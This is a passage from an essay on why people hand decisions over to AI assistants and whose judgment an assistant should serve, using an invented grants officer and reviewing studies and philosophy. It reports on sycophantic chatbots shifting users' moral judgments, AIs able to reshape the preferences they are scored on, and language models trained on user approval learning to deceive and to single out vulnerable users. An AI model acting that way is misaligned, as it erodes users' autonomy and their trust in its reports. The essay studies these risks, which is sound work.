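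The high ratings have several possible explanations. A user might approve because she was tired and the assistant spared her some work, because her standards had slipped, or because she had good reason to defer. Akrasia is also possible, since people can enjoy doing something they think they shouldn't, such as eating a second dessert.

Experiments can show more directly whether an AI changes people's judgments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't, and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. People also trusted the flattering chatbots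 more. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues that covers two of the experiments, participants rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use such a chatbot again.

This supports part of the third view, because people's verdicts moved in a direction they probably welcomed. But the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves rather than from flattery. The users also had what seemed to them a good reason to change their minds. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and an impartial second opinion is worth taking seriously. A judgment shift could therefore feel the same to the person as a reasonable change of mind, even though the second opinion in this case was worthless.

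### Following advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow an AI's advice. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK and had most of them talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60 percent said they had followed it.

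People's intentions immediately after the conversation strongly predicted whether they followed the AI's advice, so most of those who followed it were probably doing what they had meant to do. Weakness of will, if there was any in this experiment, was more likely among people who intended to follow the advice, for example to exercise, and then didn't.

The results don't show whether those intentions were reasonable. Talking about a personal problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies, but people can have good reason to follow advice that turns out not to make them happier. The researchers also relied on people's reports of what they had done, and didn't ask them beforehand what they thought best. They therefore couldn't tell whether the AI had talked someone out of a sound plan or helped them make one.

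People can also accept an AI's answers without judging them at all, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong.

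| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

These people don't seem to have been acting against their judgment, since those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 percent on average, against 65 percent). Consulting it wasn't clearly a mistake either. If the chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, people with access to it got about 51 percent right overall, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". The clearer fault is that chatbot users were about 12 points more confident but only about 5 points more accurate.

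In two further experiments, the pattern persisted under time pressure and when people were both paid for correct answers and given feedback. The second result is harder to defend as reasonable trust, because people then had a motive to check the chatbot's answers and some evidence that it made mistakes.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. A person who would otherwise have said "I don't know" has no judgment of her own for the AI to override. If she is at fault, it is for forming a belief too easily.

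But people do sometimes respond to the quality of an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. That is some evidence for the fourth view, since people who had stopped thinking would have accepted good and bad justifications equally often.

### Wanting an AI more and liking it less

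Mele's account of akrasia relies on the idea that people can want something more strongly than they value it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between wanting an AI and liking it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open AI model to make versions that differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and these participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

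At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After the month, people who had used those versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

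The researchers treated sadness at parting as a measure of wanting, and sorted participants by how their own wanting and liking changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The finding that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less means little by itself. Wanting rose in 68 percent of participants and liking fell in 41 percent, so about 28 percent would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also talked about emotional subjects, the figure was one more for every 11.

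Wanting and liking diverged for some people, partly because of the AI's design. This makes akrasia more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because liking something differs from judging it best. A person can enjoy her physiotherapy less every week and still rightly think that she should continue. Participants' ratings of the AI's helpfulness stayed about the same for both kinds of version, so there is little sign that growing attachment inflated their opinion of its usefulness, as the third view might predict it would. The researchers also set the schedule for talking to the AI, so participants had few chances to show whether they would use it more than they thought they should.

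### Users who would rather rely on AI less

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked people directly about their reliance on AI. They studied the use of language models as "oracles", meaning authorities on subjective personal questions such as whether to leave a job. Asking the AI to make the choice counts as oracle use, but asking it for a good place to start does not. Oracle use increased between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public collections. The researchers found similar trends in 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their chat histories.

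The volunteers then saw an analysis of their own use. They had tended to underestimate how often they treated AI as an oracle. They were often surprised and dissatisfied by what they saw, and said they meant to use AI this way less often.

The volunteers' surprise counts against akrasia, though this does look like weakness of some kind. If they had judged, each time they asked the AI to decide, that they should decide for themselves, they would probably have had a better idea of how often they asked. Their histories fit a drift in small steps better, as with Quinn's dial. They may have believed in general that people should make their own decisions without noticing that this applied to the question they were typing. The analysis might also have caused some of the dissatisfaction, since few people like to learn that they consult a machine as an oracle.

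The volunteers who meant to rely on AI less would be especially worth contacting again after six months. If any of them had expected to be tempted and resolved to resist, but later used AI more, researchers could test Holton's account by asking them why.

Other heavy users do not want to cut down. Most of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reported planning to use language models more in their work. Some said that without them they would be slower and less productive. If the engineers are sincere, their actions match their judgment, which rules out akrasia. They may have learned that the tools help, or they may have to keep pace with their colleagues. A lasting judgment shift would produce the same answers, but productivity is a sensible reason to use a tool, and nothing in these replies suggests that the engineers invented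 it as an excuse.

### What a decisive study would measure

To separate the diagnoses, researchers would have to ask people, before the handover begins, how they think their decisions should be made and whether they have resolved to keep making them. They would then have to follow the same people for many months, question them both as they delegate and when they are rested, and apply tests like the offer to lock Nadia's AI ranking.

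Random assignment could show what causes people's judgments to change. Suppose researchers recruit several hundred grants officers to assess past applications with an AI's help. A random half can accept the AI's choices with one click, while the others have to copy each choice into a form, which takes almost as long as reading the application. Within each half, they randomly give some officers an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and others one that is right 80 percent. After six months, all the officers estimate how often the AI is wrong and say how much a bad award matters.

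Officers who have learned from experience should estimate a lower error rate for the better AI. The one-click button saves effort, which makes delegating more reasonable, but it doesn't change how accurate the AI is or how much a bad award matters. If officers with the button thought the AI was more accurate than officers without it did, or cared less about bad awards, convenience would have changed their judgment, as the third view predicts. The researchers would need to show everyone the same sample of the AI's results, because officers who stop reading also stop seeing its mistakes.

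Detecting akrasia would require a further measurement. At random moments when some officers were about to approve a choice, the software would ask them whether it would be better to read the application first. Those who said yes but approved the choice without reading the application would be akratic, if they answered sincerely and had time to read it. Because the question might make people more careful, the researchers would compare these officers with others the software never asked.

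Some existing experiments have parts of this design. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, and the researchers measured every week how much participants preferred AI to people for personal advice. Including a neutral AI helps separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism, and the weekly measurements can show when a preference begins to change. But people can prefer AI advice without judging that it would be best to follow it, and three weeks is short compared with Nadia's year.

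A longer study would also have to report individual histories alongside averages. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If handovers are similarly concentrated, the average might barely change while a few people hand over most of their decisions, some because they are tired and others because they have checked that the AI does better.

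## Whose judgment counts when the earlier and later self disagree?

Even if Nadia's assistant knows why she stopped reading the applications, it may not know whether to serve her earlier or later self. If she is akratic, she believes she should be reading them even as she approves the list. The assistant can then side with her current judgment over her click, without appealing to an earlier or later Nadia. If her judgment shifts but returns by morning, the case is almost as easy, because she will soon object to what she did.

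A lasting shift is a harder case. In December Nadia approves the list, thinks she is right to, and will still think so next month. Only her January self disagrees. To side with that earlier self, the assistant would have to set aside everything Nadia now says and does because of something she thought eleven months ago.

### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Years later his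 ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit contrasts this case with that of someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he pleads for them. The friend can ignore the pleading because addiction clouds judgment. But most people believe that a person whose judgment is clear can always release others from promises they made to him. The middle-aged Russian may be calm and sane, in which case his wife needs some other reason to refuse him.

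Parfit finds one in his account of personal identity. He holds that being the same person over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and that psychological connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character can be strong or weak. Just as historians can divide England's past into successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon and medieval England, we can speak of earlier and later selves where the connections within a life are weak. The wife may then think that she made her promise to the young man she married, that only he could release her, and that he is gone. Parfit claims only that his account makes this way of thinking more plausible.

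Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same reasoning undermines the young man's plan. Parfit also thinks a self's promises can't bind other selves. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away that self's inheritance. The wife has probably changed too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, which should leave him at least some power to release her.

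Even if Parfit's argument withstood these objections, it would give little support to Nadia's January judgment, because a year of grant rounds changes a person much less than losing a political faith does. In December she remembers January well, has the same job and friends, and may never have thought of reading applications as essential to who she is. If the assistant should still give weight to her January judgment, the reason can't be that the person who made it no longer exists.

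### The case for each self

The best reason to follow Nadia's January judgment is that nothing relevant may have changed since. If her December judgment came from tiredness and excuses, she has learned nothing that counts against the January one, which she made when she was rested and in practice. Always following the later judgment would also share the flaw in Bratman's no-regret condition, because the assistant would give in to the temptations that changed Nadia's mind most completely.

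But Nadia in December has to live with the arrangement and answer for it, and she has seen a year of the AI's work. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes the worry that people who act on preferences they have given up are letting the "dead hand of the past" move them. If earlier judgments could overrule later ones even when she was thinking clearly, Nadia couldn't change her mind about anything unless her earlier self had agreed.

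One could give both selves some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. An assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to her past selves, which seems hard to defend. But the proposal doesn't specify how much weight Nadia's values in January should get, and that again depends on why she changed her mind.

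The later self seems to have the stronger claim if she is of sound mind, because only she can still hear and answer objections. Her January self's disagreement is a good reason to raise the question with her again, but it doesn't override her later judgment.

This changes if the assistant helped to cause the shift. Suppose it told Nadia every month that her time was too valuable for reading, and mentioned only its successes. It can't then treat her approval as independent permission, any more than a salesman can cite the signature of a customer he misled. But an assistant can also change her mind legitimately, by choosing well and reporting its mistakes honestly. A useful test is whether its influence would have worked just as well if its choices had been bad. Flattery would have worked anyway, but the comparison on 60 old grants would not have persuaded her. Even if flattery discredits Nadia's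 December judgment, her January judgment of the AI may still have been wrong, so the question is open again.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes documents in which people consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under circumstances they specify. These documents suit people with illnesses such as bipolar disorder, who may lose the capacity to make treatment decisions during a crisis, refuse help, and regret the refusal after recovering. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, the patient and a representative of the treatment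 team both sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and updated it in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023). Scholten and colleagues describe its safeguards. The patient must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional treating her, and an independent physician must assess her capacity. The directive must specify when treatment should begin, what it should consist of, its maximum length, and when it must stop. Legal authorisation can still take more than four weeks, a long time in a crisis. German law doesn't let patients instruct professionals to treat them involuntarily on the patients' own terms. In England and Wales, a patient can ask in advance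 to be assessed when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary.

Evidence that self-binding directives work is limited. Psychiatric advance directives in general significantly reduce involuntary admissions, but Scholten and colleagues compare opinions about the self-binding kind in three countries, not patients' outcomes. The people consulted thought the directives could help patients avoid harms they had defined themselves, such as debts or damaged relationships. They also thought a directive could make force unnecessary, since a relative can remind the patient what she decided and persuade her to accept help. They worried mostly about practical problems. Relatives or professionals might pressure the patient as she writes, the document might go out of date, and it can be hard to tell whether someone showing early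 signs of a crisis has already lost capacity. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* calls this last problem the main concern.

Ethicists have also worried that the patient in crisis might not be the same self who signed. Few if any of the people consulted raised this worry. One likely reason is that patients usually recover and can then say whether they are glad the doctors overruled them.

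Nadia's passing shifts partly resemble these cases. On a grants evening she is tired, she foresaw that she would be, and she will see things differently in the morning. If she had asked in January for a lock on the AI's ranking, the assistant would have some reason to keep it on when she complained at five o'clock. Her lasting shift, however, has almost none of the features that justify a Ulysses contract. She would pass a physician's assessment of competence on any day of the year. Her views changed so slowly that there was no warning sign at the start, and she won't return to her old outlook and thank anyone for holding her to it.

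Some writers have proposed contracts that doctors would enforce even when a competent patient objects. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes them for patients with that diagnosis. Overruling a competent grants officer who wants to stop work for the day is harder to justify than overruling a competent patient who may be in danger.

### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

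Dementia is closer to Nadia's case in that the earlier outlook doesn't return. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Suppose that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and that she now catches pneumonia. Dworkin distinguished people's experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a tune, from their critical interests, which concern what would make their life as a whole a good one. Margo still has pleasures, but Dworkin thought she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole. He concluded that her earlier view still stood and that respect for her autonomy required doctors to follow it.

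The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She argued that healthy people may misjudge what life with dementia will be like, and that by the time they can find out, they can no longer revise their instructions. She also argued that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about whether their lives have a coherent shape. In her view, the woman with dementia is enjoying herself, and following the document would sacrifice her interests to convictions she no longer has.

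Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both of their arguments favour Nadia's judgment in December over her judgment in January. Dworkin gave authority to the earlier decision because the patient could no longer make a new one of the same kind, whereas Nadia can. Dresser's point about ignorance also applies to Nadia, since in January she had not seen how the AI chose.

A narrower version of Dworkin's argument might still support Nadia's January judgment. If she is now so out of practice that she can't tell a good application from a bad one, she has lost a capacity that matters for this question, though she is competent in every other way. Her January opinion of what careful reading can reveal might then deserve more trust than her current one. But unlike Margo, she can regain the capacity, so this is a reason to help her practise before she decides rather than decide for her.

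### When an assistant can change what it is trying to satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request is like the one the Russian made to his wife, but the assistant may also be able to influence what Alice comes to want.

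Researchers usually score an AI's actions with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set S of situations the world can be in
- a set Θ of states of mind the person can be in, covering whatever affects her evaluations
- a set A of actions open to the AI
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind after action a
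- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ

T includes the person's state of mind, so the AI's actions can change how the person will evaluate its later actions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so someone has to decide which function to use to score the whole series of events.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob gives 10 points to each step at which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him a theory. A single showing converts him. He then gives 100 points to each showing and −100 to being left alone. Over three steps, the totals are:

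| Preferences used to score each step | AI never shows theories | AI always shows theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at that step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will convert him if it plans over three or more steps. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. An AI that maximises his final satisfaction will convert him even over one step. Neither AI has to be designed to mislead Bob, since changing him is the easiest way to satisfy him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change, an AI that maximises current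 satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

We can't tell from the numbers whether this is bad. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana, who is on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Many people would side with the later Diana but with the earlier Bob, so no rule based only on the mathematics can get both cases right. Nadia might be like either of them, since flattery and a fair test could change her preferences by the same amount.

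Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI could follow:

| Standard | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Her preferences at the end | Gives no weight to objections she has lost |
| Initial | Her preferences at the start | Can keep her from changing for good reasons |
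| Natural shifts | The preferences she would have had without the AI | Rules out helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Her current preferences, without altering how they would have developed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Her preferences about the next step only | Can still reward quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
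| ParetoUD | Results that every self she could become finds at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Even the initial standard doesn't reliably protect the earlier self. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and keep pushing after he has come to hate poetry.

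These incentives can affect real training. Carroll and colleagues argue that training language models on people's ratings resembles the final standard, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Real users may react differently from simulated ones.

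Later work has looked for an approach that avoids both manipulation and inaction. *Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real settings. It proposes limits, both at each step and in total, on how far an AI may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. The limit on the total matters for a handover because each of Nadia's monthly changes was small. But a limit on distance would restrict an honest demonstration as much as flattery. A further requirement, that the AI not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, does separate the two, but it wouldn't catch an assistant that left Nadia's beliefs alone and made her care less about the applicants.

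It is also hard to tell why preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, they changed their answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices didn't show which. Nadia also looked at less and less over her year.

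### Would she endorse it on reflection?

If neither Nadia's January judgment nor her December judgment has automatic authority, one could ask what she would approve after calm and informed thought. This standard, endorsement on reflection, doesn't favour either date. Under it, her January view counts for less where it rested on ignorance of the AI's accuracy, and her December view counts for less where it rests on excuses she would give up if she had a free morning to look at the evidence.

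But the person who reflects has also been through the year, so her approval might resemble the adaptive preferences that Elster described. If she talked the matter over with the assistant, it could also influence her reflection. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a chatbot moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with AI material they couldn't interact with. The chatbot didn't name any values or argue for them. By the next task, the priorities had moved back towards their earlier positions. Nadia could therefore avoid this effect by waiting a while and thinking without the assistant, but waiting would do much less about habits formed over a year.

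One could try to imagine a Nadia free of all such influences. Carroll and colleagues mention the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything. Nobody can reach these states, so someone has to guess what the ideal Nadia would say. If the assistant guesses, it could easily attribute its own opinion to her.

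Experience shapes everyone, so being shaped by it can't by itself disqualify Nadia from reflecting. She would do better to undo the particular influence under suspicion. She could get back into practice, study a fair sample of the AI's mistakes, and talk to a colleague who never stopped reading. If she still approved of the handover afterward, her approval would be much less likely to be a product of the handover alone.

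The earlier self can also have a say in how she changes, even if she has none in the result. In January Nadia couldn't know whether the AI would prove accurate, but she could have said that she would accept being convinced by a fair test but not being worn down by deadlines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences of this kind, and think adding them may be useful. Such preferences have limits too, since the young Russian might have rejected every route to a change of mind, including good evidence that his plan would harm the peasants.

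Some disagreements would remain even after all of this. Suppose Nadia is rested, back in practice and right about how accurate the AI is, but has still given up her January belief that applicants are owed a human reader. She has corrected her mistakes on reflection, and she and her earlier self still differ in values. Her present answer should probably stand, since she runs the programme and can still be persuaded. But if the assistant talked her out of the old belief by means she would have rejected in January, her present answer doesn't show that it did nothing wrong.

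## What a faithful assistant should do under each diagnosis

At 5:40 one December evening, Nadia types "just approve them all". Her assistant is faithful, meaning it tries to do what she wants and has no competing aims. The right reply depends on what she wants, which depends on why she stopped reading. Suppose for now that the assistant knows the reason.

Whatever the reason for the handover, if the award letters state that a member of staff has read each application and nobody has, the assistant should point this out before it sends them.

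### If she still thinks she should be reading

If Nadia is akratic, she judges at that moment that reading would be better, but she wants to go home. The assistant can serve that judgment by reminding her of it and making it easier to act on. It might reply: "This morning you said you should read the close calls yourself. There are six. I can put each budget beside the project plan, so it should take about half an hour."

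The offer probably helps more than the reminder. In the earlier model, Nadia reads an application only when v × p, the value she places on reading it, is greater than w × c, the effort she feels. With v × p at 5, c at 4 and w at 1.5, the effort feels like 6, so she doesn't read it. If a better layout cuts c to 3, the effort feels like 4.5 and she reads it, although she is as tired as before. The assistant shouldn't save her effort by giving her another summary, since that is how the handover began. It could also hide its ranking until she has formed her own view.

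There is little reason to call this reply paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with Nadia for her own good and against her wishes, because the assistant appeals to a judgment she holds now and she can simply repeat her request. If she does, the assistant should approve the list, even though her better judgment is against approving. Awarding the grants is her job, and she is entitled to do it in a way she thinks second best. Her judgment may also be the worse guide, as it was for Arpaly's Emily, who would have stayed in the chemistry programme if an assistant had enforced her better judgment.

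If Nadia is breaking a resolution, the assistant should remind her of it without reopening the argument. It might say, "In January you decided to read every first-time applicant in full, even on evenings when you were tired. There are three in this round." This helps her rehearse the resolution rather than reconsider it. Asking "Do you still think it's worth reading them?" invites her to weigh the question again when she is least fit to, even though it sounds more respectful. If she sincerely believes she is keeping the resolution, as in Schwenkler's cases, the assistant should add a fact, such as "You have opened none of the forty applications."

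A short reminder is safer than one that also restates the reasons for reading. Karniol and Miller's findings suggest that restating them could backfire if Nadia thinks reading is only slightly better than going home, and the assistant will seldom know whether she does. But the evidence comes from children choosing between treats, so it doesn't show that giving reasons usually backfires with adults at work.

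Whether the reminder is paternalistic depends partly on what Nadia asked for. If she said in January, "Tell me when I start skipping them", the assistant is carrying out an instruction. If she only mentioned her resolution in passing, she may not expect to hear about it eleven months later, and one reminder is probably enough. Withholding the list would be harder to justify, and the assistant should do it only if she asked for a lock and agreed on how she could later remove it.

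### If her judgment has shifted

If the shift in Nadia's judgment is a passing one, the assistant should offer to delay the decision. It might say, "The funders don't need this until noon tomorrow. Shall I bring it back at nine?" Nadia sincerely thinks that approving the list is best, so it would be inaccurate to tell her that she judges otherwise, and arguing with her while she is tired would probably achieve little. By morning she may change her mind on her own.

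Waiting works only if the cause of the shift disappears overnight, as tiredness usually does. But if Nadia approves instead of reading because the benefits of reading come later, she will have the same problem at nine. In the earlier discounting example, she prefers approving whenever she has to choose on the spot. The assistant should then ask her at least two days before the next round how she wants to handle it, because from that distance she prefers reading. It could also offer to lock the ranking in line with her answer.

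Suggesting a delay is barely paternalistic if Nadia can say no. It would be manipulative for the assistant to invent a delay, for example by pretending the approval system was slow. If the list really is due at six, the assistant should say so and approve it.

With a lasting shift, waiting until morning would achieve nothing, because Nadia will think the same then. The assistant should show her the earlier view and the record, and let her decide. There is no need to do this at twenty to six. It could approve the list and ask for twenty minutes on a free morning to go over how the year went. It would then show her:

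- what she wrote in January, in her own words
- how many applications she read in each round
- a sample of cases in which her notes and its ranking disagreed
- how the funded projects turned out, including its mistakes

An assistant that picks the examples can easily steer the decision, so it should draw the sample at random or let a colleague choose. If it had told Nadia every month that her time was too valuable for reading, it should also include that in the record.

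The charge of paternalism is strongest here, because Nadia is competent and sees nothing wrong. *Who's in Charge?* holds that people must discover their values for themselves, and warns that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering that user. An assistant that treated the January Nadia as the real one would make this mistake. Showing her the record is milder, since the record consists of facts about her own work that she could have looked up. But it still influences her, so the assistant should do it once and accept her answer.

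### If she has good reason, or no choice

If Nadia has tested the AI and found that it chooses better than she does, the assistant should approve the list. It can still mention things she would want to know, for example that one applicant proposes a kind of project it has never ranked. But it shouldn't lecture her about staying in practice, because that would suggest she hadn't thought about who should decide, when she has.

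The assistant should also comply if her funders' deadlines leave her no choice. Reminding her of January would only repeat what she already regrets, but it can help with the constraint. If she has twenty minutes, it could find the three applications where her reading is most likely to change the result. It could also offer to draft a request for a later deadline, or a letter proposing that both charities keep a human reader, which might get them out of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

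Millions of justified approvals can still add up to a loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues would point out. But if Nadia's assistant refused her, her charity would probably just lose its funding. Funders or governments could relieve the pressure on every charity at once, which her assistant cannot do.

Nadia's wishes also don't fully settle the matter. Paternalism concerns a person's own good, but her choices affect applicants who have no say in them. If the trustees require a person to read every application, she can't waive the rule by herself, however good her reasons. The assistant should then tell her that the list doesn't meet the rule and suggest that she ask the trustees about it. This would protect the applicants without requiring the assistant to judge her willpower.

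### When the assistant doesn't know why

In practice the assistant will be unsure which explanation is right, and different explanations can call for conflicting replies. The table gives an invented example, with scores for how much harm each reply would do to Nadia and the applicants under each of three explanations. The expected harm of a reply is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities at the top. Outside pressure would fall under reasonable change, because the assistant should comply in both cases.

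| Reply | Akrasia (0.3) | Judgment shift (0.2) | Reasonable change (0.5) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply silently** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| **Ask once, then comply** | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3.1 |
| **Decline** | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6.2 |

For example, asking once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.1. It helps less with a shift than with akrasia, because a person whose judgment has shifted will often sincerely tell the assistant to go ahead. Asking is still the best of the three replies here, even though the most likely explanation is reasonable change, in which case asking would waste a moment of her time.

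The answer depends on the probabilities. Let r be the probability of a reasonable change, and keep the rest split 3 to 2 between akrasia and a shift. The expected costs are then:

- **Comply silently:** 10(1 − r)
- **Ask once, then comply:** 5.2(1 − r) + r
- **Decline:** 2.4(1 − r) + 10r

Complying silently is better than asking when r is above 4.8/5.8, or about 0.83. Declining is better than asking when r is below 2.8/11.8, or about 0.24. Asking is best in between. If the grants were small enough to halve the harm from akrasia and from a shift under each reply, silent compliance would instead be best when r is above about 0.71.

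The range in which declining wins is suspect because the table scores how the evening turns out and gives no weight to Nadia's right to decide. If we add a 3-point penalty to every outcome of declining, for overruling a competent adult, then at r = 0 declining scores 5.4 and asking scores 5.2, where lower is better. The gap widens as r rises, so declining is never best with this split. Anyone who thinks the assistant should sometimes refuse Nadia for her own good has to argue that the penalty for overruling her should be less than 3 points.

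The assistant also needs a question that suits several diagnoses. It could ask, "Six of these are close calls. Do you want to see those first, or shall I approve everything?" This gives an akratic Nadia an easy way to act on her judgment, and the Nadia who tested the AI can answer with one click. Neither has to defend herself, and a tired person isn't drawn into a debate about whether reading is worthwhile.

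Asking the same question every month would work much less well, because Nadia would become irritated and soon click through it without reading, as people do with cookie notices. Suppose by the tenth round the losses from asking have risen to 8, 9 and 3. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.7, which is higher than that of complying silently.

The assistant can avoid this by learning from her first answer. Suppose she replies that she compared its choices with her own in October, and the charity's files contain the comparison. If people who have reasonably changed their minds give such an answer 90 percent of the time, and people who are akratic or whose judgment has shifted give one 10 percent of the time, r rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. That is above 0.83, so the assistant should stop asking, at least until a new model replaces the one she tested. If she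 instead says "I know I should read them, but I can't face it", akrasia becomes much more likely. The assistant could then usefully make the reading easier next time, since it would learn little more by repeating the question.

### What developers ask of their models

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its assistant Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable when it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the person's interest.

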